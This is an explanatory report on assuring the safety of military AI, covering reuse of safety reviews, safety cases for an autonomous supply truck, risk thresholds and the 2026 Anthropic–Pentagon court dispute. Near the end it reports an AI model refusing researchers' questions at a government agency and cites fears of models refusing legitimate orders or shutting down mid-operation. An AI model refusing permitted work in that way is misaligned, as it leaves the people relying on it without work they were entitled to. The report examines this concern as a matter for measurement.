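Suppose there is also a one-in-ten chance that the gun has a flaw that would eventually kill one friendly pilot, and that a review would find the flaw. The review would then prevent 0.1 deaths on average, but if it took more than two months, the delay would cause more deaths than that. The base may be able to avoid this delay by using the gun during the review under a temporary restriction, such as a ban on firing while friendly aircraft are nearby.

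Officials are unlikely to make this comparison well if they record only one side of it. Every denial is now labeled a risk and sent to the task force. A hasty approval leaves no similar record until somebody is hurt, and a near miss may leave none at all. If units also had to report near misses with counter-drone weapons to the task force, it could see when haste had become the greater danger.

### When an old safety review still holds

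Reusing a safety review can save months without adding risk, as long as the facts the review depended on are still true. If the Army has reviewed a supply truck and the Marine Corps buys the identical truck for similar tracks, a second team reading the same documents will mostly repeat the first team's work.

| What has happened since the review | What the old review still supports | What needs new evidence |
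|---|---|---|
| Another unit receives identical trucks for similar tracks | Almost everything | Whether its soldiers have trained with the truck |
| Developers change the cargo list | The findings on brakes and detector | Whether the change can affect other programs |
| Developers retrain the detector | The findings on brakes and radio | Detection of people in all approved conditions |
| A unit wants to drive in snow | The findings on the brake code | Detection of people and stopping distances |
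| Another unit reports a near miss | It depends on the cause | Whether the reviewers considered that hazard |

In the last row, the truck and its surroundings are unchanged, but the army has learned that the review missed something. Officials who applied a ban on repeated reviews literally could refuse to look again because there had been no material change. The Patriot's clock was also unchanged after the Israeli crews had measured its error, but the safety of long running times clearly needed a new assessment. A credible report of an unsafe outcome should therefore count as a material change.

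A weapon's setting can matter as much as its software. A counter-drone gun reviewed for a desert outpost may work the same way at a base beside a civilian airport, where many more aircraft could be mistaken for drones. Officials who look only for changes to the gun will find none and reuse the review. Directive 3000.09, as issued in 2023, partly guards against this for autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons by requiring the services to watch also for changes in a weapon's surroundings that call for new tests.

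Small updates raise another difficulty, because each may look too minor to justify a new review. Suppose each monthly update has a 2 per cent chance of introducing a serious hazard. After a year, the chance that at least one has done so is

1 − 0.98^12 ≈ 22 per cent.

Reviewers should therefore compare the current version with the last one they examined, and not merely with last month's.

A second review of an unchanged system can also be worthwhile if the new team uses a different method, as the STPA team did with the uncrewed aircraft after its mandatory reviews. The memorandum's rule makes most sense for repeat reviews that apply the same method to the same evidence.

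Reviewers can make a review quick and safe to reuse by ending it with a list of the facts it relied on. For an anti-drone gun, these could include the software version, the radar model, the kinds of drone it was tested against and the amount of friendly air traffic nearby. A base that wants the gun could check the list in an afternoon. If only the air traffic differs, the reviewers can re-examine only that point.

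## Safety cases and the decision to accept risk

A *safety case* is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in stated operating conditions. Someone with authority reads the case and decides whether to accept the *residual risk*, the risk that remains after all safety measures. Proofs, tests and field records each support part of that decision, and the case must show which part.

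### Claims, arguments, evidence and doubts

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual layout of a safety case. A *claim* is a statement that is either true or false, such as "the truck stops within 12 metres on a dry track". *Evidence* is a record that establishes a fact, such as measurements of 500 stops. The *argument* is the reasoning that leads from the evidence to the claim, here that the test truck's brakes are typical of those on every truck the army will buy. A reader can trust all 500 measurements and still reject the argument, perhaps because the test truck had new brake pads.

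A useful case also states its assumptions, such as a maximum truck load of ten tonnes, and its counter-evidence, such as a stop that took 13 metres. If a case contains no counter-evidence, the truck may be very safe, or the people who wrote it may not have looked for any.

### A short case for the supply truck

The main claim might be that the truck strikes a soldier at most once in 20,000 encounters, which is the rate of the human drivers it replaces. This claim would apply only by day, on dry tracks, at up to 8 metres per second and among soldiers who have trained with the truck. Six smaller claims support the main claim.

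| Claim | Main evidence | Assumption | Counter-evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analysts have found the hazards that matter | STPA, accident reports | They thought of the relevant situations | No method proves a list complete |
| The truck stops when commanded | Proof about the stop logic, measured stops | The hardware works | One stop in ten takes over 10 metres |
| The detector recognises soldiers in the truck's path | 60,000 encounters with dummies and no strike | Dummies resemble soldiers | Every dummy was standing |
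| The monitor stops the truck if the detector fails | Tests on recorded detector failures | The two fail for different reasons | The scanner's beam passes over a prone soldier |
| People can act on warnings | Trials with supervisors and soldiers | The supervisor is watching the right truck | He needs 28 metres to stop it |
| The army hears of new dangers in time | Near-miss reports, confirmed safety notices | Soldiers report near misses | Many do not |

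The detector and the monitor back each other up, so a soldier is safe if either works. However, both fail when a soldier is prone, and the supervisor is too far away to help. The safety case is therefore weaker than this redundancy suggests, and the claim that the detector recognises soldiers is the weakest of its six claims.

It is also cheap to repair. Suppose one soldier in 500 on the track is lying down, and the army sets aside a fifth of its allowance of strikes, or one in 100,000 encounters, for prone soldiers. The truck may then hit at most

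500 / 100,000 = 0.5 per cent

of the prone soldiers in its path. By the rule of three, 600 clean passes at prone dummies would support that figure, and four trucks could complete them in five days. The remaining allowance of one strike in 25,000 encounters requires 75,000 clean encounters with upright dummies instead of 60,000. Without the table, a manager with time for more tests might have spent all of it on standing dummies.

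### AMLAS, a method for the machine-learning part

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems* (AMLAS), published in 2021 by Richard Hawkins and colleagues at the University of York, describes a method for building this part of a case. Each of its six stages produces documents and a piece of the argument for the safety case. For the truck's detector, the stages would run as follows.

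1. **Scoping.** Engineers work out which of the truck's safety requirements the detector must meet. If the brakes need up to 12 metres and the software takes half a second, in which the truck travels another 4, the detector must report a person at least 16 metres away.
2. **Requirements.** They turn this into measurable targets for performance and robustness, such as finding 99.5 per cent of people at 16 metres, in any posture and with some dust on the lens.
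3. **Data.** They write down what the pictures must contain and check that the collection is relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. They keep separate sets for training, for the developers' own tests and for verification.
4. **Learning.** The developers train the detector, test it, and record why they chose this kind of model and these settings.
5. **Verification.** Engineers check the finished detector against the targets, using pictures that its developers have not seen and, where possible, formal proof.
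6. **Deployment.** They install the detector in the truck, test the two together, and plan for bad inputs and wrong outputs.

Engineers go back to an earlier stage when a later one exposes a problem. As with the draft aviation standard, engineers would see from a written requirement such as "in any posture" that pictures of prone soldiers were missing. Without that requirement, they could complete all six stages without noticing a problem and produce the same faulty detector.

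AMLAS suits a detector that developers train on labelled images and then freeze. It is much harder to apply to a general-purpose model that an army buys ready-made, because the army cannot set data requirements for text that a company collected years earlier.

### The Nimrod review

On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a large reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air. It exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had probably reached a hot air duct in a compartment without fire protection.

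The Nimrod had a safety case, which its manufacturer, BAE Systems, and a Ministry of Defence project team drew up between 2001 and 2005. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), the government-commissioned report on the loss by the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave, concluded that careful work on the case would have caught the danger. The people involved assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for some 30 years, and the case became paperwork to support that assumption. When BAE Systems presented its work as finished, it had left more than 40 per cent of the hazards open and more than 30 per cent unclassified.

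Long service is evidence of safety, but weaker evidence than it seems. By the rule of three, even 30 years without a serious fire in a fleet would show, with 95% confidence, only that the fleet's rate is no more than one fire every ten years.

The Nimrod safety case failed even though it had an independent adviser, the company QinetiQ, so the usual remedy of independent challenge is not enough when the independence is only formal. An adviser asked to confirm that a process was followed will read the case differently from one asked to find the best reason for refusing it. Haddon-Cave wanted shorter documents, called "risk cases", written with the people who operate the aircraft. Britain set up a Military Aviation Authority in 2010 and made named officers, called duty holders, personally responsible for risks to life.

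### Doubts that stay in the file

Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby designed a stricter form of safety case, Assurance 2.0, in which the case's writers must record *defeaters*, reasons why a claim, an argument or a piece of evidence might be wrong. For example, "All the dummies were standing" is a defeater for the claim about the truck's detector. The writers must refute it with evidence, change the truck or the claim, or leave it in the case as a residual doubt for the approving official to weigh. They may stop when no known doubt would change the decision.

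Assurance 2.0 also has authors assess how strongly a piece of evidence supports a claim over its opposite. Suppose the detector misses either one prone soldier in 10,000 or one in 100. The better detector would complete 300 passes at prone dummies without a miss 97 per cent of the time and the worse one only 5 per cent of the time, so a clean result is about 20 times as likely with the better detector. The 60,000 passes at standing dummies would probably have gone equally well with either detector, so they don't help distinguish between the two.

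Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, hold that defeaters long ago answered the charge of confirmation bias in safety cases. That seems too generous. A team that already believes its aircraft is safe will record few doubts, and mostly ones that are easy to answer. Outsiders would probably do better, particularly if their fee depended on finding doubts that force a change.

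Field data can raise doubts that nobody thought of. Suppose the trucks' logs from the first month show that one soldier in 50 is lying down, not the one in 500 assumed in the safety case. The 600 clean passes still support a miss rate of at most 0.5 per cent, but that now allows up to one strike in 10,000 encounters from prone soldiers alone, twice the army's whole allowance. The evidence is no longer enough to support the approval, and the army should restrict the truck until it has run more tests. Someone has to compare the logs with the assumptions regularly to catch such changes.

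### Cases for general-purpose AI

Safety cases were first developed for systems with precise specifications and known failure modes. Lee and colleagues give three reasons why they suit generative AI poorly. Developers discover what a model can do after training it, and some behaviour appears only in tests that resemble deployment. There is often no agreed right answer to score the model's output against. The company that supplies the model may also update it without asking the organisation that wrote the safety case.

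They propose reusable templates for safety cases, with patterns for recurring problems such as frequent updates or the lack of right answers. They also imagine software that would assemble a case from test results, a second tool that outside assessors would use to check it, and a shared registry of approved versions. Their worked example is an AI system that evaluates government tenders, so the approach has not yet been tested against an enemy or on a moving vehicle.

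Two types of argument in this literature matter for armed forces. An *inability argument* is that a model cannot do some harmful thing, such as carry out a cyber attack. It is of little use for a weapon, because the army wants the weapon to be able to do harm and needs assurance about when it will do so. A *marginal-risk argument* is that the system is no worse than what it replaces. The truck's safety case is a marginal-risk argument, so it depends on how well the drivers' safety has been measured.

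Khlaaf and Myers West object to how AI companies use the term "safety case". A safety case is supposed to show that a system meets a threshold somebody else has set, but Google DeepMind's framework uses safety cases to help set the threshold. They also criticise claims such as a model "not causing large-scale catastrophe", because no evidence could confirm or refute them without a definition and a number. That criticism is fair, and it would apply equally to a truck's safety case if its only claim were "no serious incidents".

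### Do safety cases make anything safer?

There is little direct evidence that safety cases make systems safer. After a fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in 1988, Britain began to require a safety case for every offshore installation, and no disaster on that scale has happened in its waters since. But the government also moved inspection to a different regulator, and operators changed their equipment, so nobody can say how much safety cases contributed. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), Nancy Leveson, the developer of STPA, found little empirical evidence that the approach works and warned that people who set out to argue that a system is safe tend to find evidence that supports that conclusion.

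A small experiment could test whether safety cases help reviewers find flaws. Researchers could give two groups of reviewers the same evidence about a vehicle, with the same planted flaws, presented to one group as a safety case and to the other as separate reports. They could then count how many flaws each group found. Until there are such results, the best argument for safety cases is that they make an approval easier to check and to reopen.

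### Who signs, and on what basis

Britain builds its military approvals around the safety case. Defence Standard 00-056, which the Ministry of Defence writes into contracts, requires the contractor to argue that the system is safe for a given use in a given environment, and largely leaves the choice of methods to the contractor. Risks are also expected to be *as low as reasonably practicable*, which means that a safety measure is required unless its cost would be grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. If lowering the scanner on 200 trucks costs £60,000 and would probably save one life in ten years, an official could hardly justify leaving it where it is.

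The ministry added JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, for AI in November 2024. This internal directive covers ethics, law, safety and security over a system's whole life, and requires each major part of the ministry to appoint a senior officer for responsible AI. It sets out what people must consider and who is accountable, but does not specify an acceptable failure rate.

American practice relies more on rank. Under the Pentagon's acquisition rules, a programme manager can accept a Medium or Low risk, a programme executive officer must accept a Serious one, and the armed service's top acquisition official must accept a High one. This makes it clear who decided. But analysts rated the truck's risk Serious when they calculated it per encounter and High when they calculated it over ten years, so the method of calculation also determines who must accept the risk.

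MIL-STD-882E does not require a safety case. A programme may therefore send the official who accepts the risk a hazard list, test reports and, under the 2026 software instruction that MeriTalk describes, a "software evidence package", without any single document that uses this evidence to argue that the system is acceptably safe. The official must then build that argument alone or trust that someone else has. The British and American systems would combine well if programmes had to submit a British-style safety case before the American official signed to accept the risk.

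In 2025 the European Defence Agency, which coordinates projects among EU governments, published a white paper meant to give those governments a common vocabulary and approach for trustworthy AI in defence. The agency cannot approve or forbid a weapon, and the EU's AI Act exempts systems built only for military use, so each government still sets its own limit on acceptable risk.

### How safe is safe enough?

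None of these documents specifies how much risk is acceptable. Khlaaf and Myers West, both of the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the AI industry, argue that elected bodies should set the limit after public debate. No such limit exists for military AI, so in their view developers have filled the gap with general benchmarks and their own standards, harming both soldiers and civilians. They expect the harm to spread beyond military AI because military and civilian standards influence each other.

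They write that systems already in use perform "far below" the thresholds accepted in other fields, and give the *safety integrity levels* used in industry as an example of an established threshold. This claim is narrower than saying that foundation models could never meet such thresholds. They support it with reported cases, such as Israel's use of AI to translate intercepted Arabic and recommend targets, rather than measured failure rates.

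| Level | Protective function fails in | Factor by which it reduces risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 to 10 per cent of the cases where it is needed | 10 to 100 |
| 2 | 0.1 to 1 per cent | 100 to 1,000 |
| 3 | 0.01 to 0.1 per cent | 1,000 to 10,000 |
| 4 | 0.001 to 0.01 per cent | 10,000 to 100,000 |

The truck's monitor would be on the border between levels 2 and 3 if it missed one in 1,000 of the detector's failures. If dust blinds both devices and the monitor misses one in ten, it barely reaches level 1.

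The choice of risk threshold can matter more than any improvement to the truck. Khlaaf and Myers West recall that Chauncey Starr, a pioneer of risk analysis, proposed an upper limit for nuclear power of 100 deaths a year per million people, or one in 10,000. Suppose a company of 120 soldiers has 24,000 encounters a year with its four trucks, and every strike is fatal. Autonomous trucks that were as safe as human drivers would kill 1.2 soldiers a year, or one in 100. To meet Starr's limit, they could strike a soldier at most once in two million encounters. Trucks twice as safe as the drivers would still kill soldiers at 50 times the rate Starr's limit allows.

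Khlaaf and Myers West reject average human performance as a threshold because AI fails in different and less predictable ways than people do. They are right that an average can hide a flaw that makes every truck fail at once. But if an army applied Starr's limit to the autonomous truck and no limit to human drivers, it would reject the truck and keep the drivers, who are more dangerous. It makes more sense to require that the truck be safer than the drivers, and to set a separate limit on how many people a shared flaw could hurt before someone stops the trucks.

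The AI Now Institute sees the lack of evidence as strong support for a moratorium on military uses of AI until sufficient assurance exists. It is reasonable to put the burden of proof on the military for target selection, where an error can kill. But a moratorium on every military use would also stop a program that predicts which truck engines will break down.

CNAS wants the Pentagon to adapt its test-safety policies to uncrewed systems. This recommendation concerns how to run tests, not what to approve for use, so it is compatible with a strict threshold for approval. An army could crash more prototypes over an empty range and use the results to meet that threshold. CNAS also wants contracts to make companies disclose which parts of a system use AI, because nobody could write an honest safety case for the system without that information.

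The Pentagon's leaders disagree with AI Now. In a strategy memorandum dated 9 January (Holland & Knight, *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda*, 2026), Hegseth told commanders that "speed wins" (quoted in Al Majalla, *From development to doctrine*). Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* quotes him as saying that the department now treats barriers in testing and evaluation as "operational risks". Inkstick's *The Pentagon’s AI Surge Is a Reckless, Unviable Defense Strategy* argues that the strategy measures success by the rate of adoption, not reliability.

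Much of the Pentagon's argument concerns falling behind rivals. The claim that delay leads to deaths is strong for counter-drone weapons but harder to apply to a system meant for a possible future war, because officials would have to guess how likely the war is and how much difference a few months would make.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic refused to allow its AI model Claude to be used for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and its dispute with the Pentagon reached the courts in 2026. In February its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company "cannot in good conscience accede" to the Pentagon's terms (Fortune, *Dario Amodei says he cannot in good conscience bow to Pentagon’s demands*, 2026). In a public statement, Anthropic acknowledged that fully autonomous weapons may prove critical to national defence but called today's frontier AI "simply not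 reliable enough" to power them. It said it had offered to help improve that reliability and the Pentagon had not accepted the offer.

On 3 March Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws, which barred its products from defence contracts. According to AP, the label is meant to protect national security systems against sabotage by foreign adversaries. Anthropic sued in two courts, which ruled differently.

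In August, Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, struck down one designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk, ruling that it was unlawful retaliation for the company's public views. Kelley (2026) reports in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* that Lin saw no meaningful threat to national security in Anthropic's products. On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation two to one. The majority cited the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during operations, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

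The appeals court asked only whether Hegseth's decision was reasonable. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) lists the government's evidence, which included Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at one agency and Anthropic's view that a possible operation would breach its terms of use. The Pentagon feared that people could die if the model refused to cooperate during an operation. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) adds that Anthropic had since resolved the refusals. The government had also dropped its claim that the company could manipulate the military version of Claude after deployment, but the court thought it enough that Anthropic trains the model and could in theory issue updates.

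The upheld designation remains in force, while a permanent injunction blocks the other, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*. Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks a rehearing is likely, but no decision had been reported by early December.

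Neither ruling decided whether Claude, or any similar model, could safely control a weapon. Anthropic worries that a model might fire when it should not, while the Pentagon worries that it might stop working when it is needed. A safety case would treat both as hazards, just as the truck's analysts listed both running over a soldier and leaving a company of soldiers without water. Testers could measure how often each failure occurs on the same set of tasks. Nothing public suggests that either side has produced such figures for a weapon. Each also has an interest in the answer; Anthropic, for example, says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in business.

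### Facts, values and whose lives count

Better evidence would narrow this dispute, which depends partly on questions of fact: how often a model picks the wrong target, how often it refuses a legitimate order, how often human crews make the same mistakes, and how many people die during a six-month delay. Some of the answers will remain uncertain until there is wartime data.

Some disagreements about accepting risk would remain even with perfect evidence. Two officials who agree that a truck will kill one soldier in 200 each year can still disagree about whether that is tolerable and who should decide. Starr thought that in a democracy technical experts should quantify a risk and leave the choice to others. By that standard, neither AI companies nor a programme office that is accountable for meeting a schedule should set the threshold. A company that declines to sell a product for a use it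 considers unsafe is making a more limited choice, though that choice has a large effect if the government has no good alternative supplier.

Khlaaf and Myers West also ask "to whom safety is afforded". Suppose driverless trucks save four drivers a year from roadside bombs but strike and kill three more people on the track than drivers would have. If the three are soldiers, the army loses one person fewer, but if they are villagers, the army has protected four of its own members and killed three people who never agreed to the risk. The total number of deaths is the same in both cases, and no test can show whether the exchange is acceptable. For a risk this high, the American rules require agreement from a representative of the troops who will use the truck, but they do not require anyone to represent the villagers.
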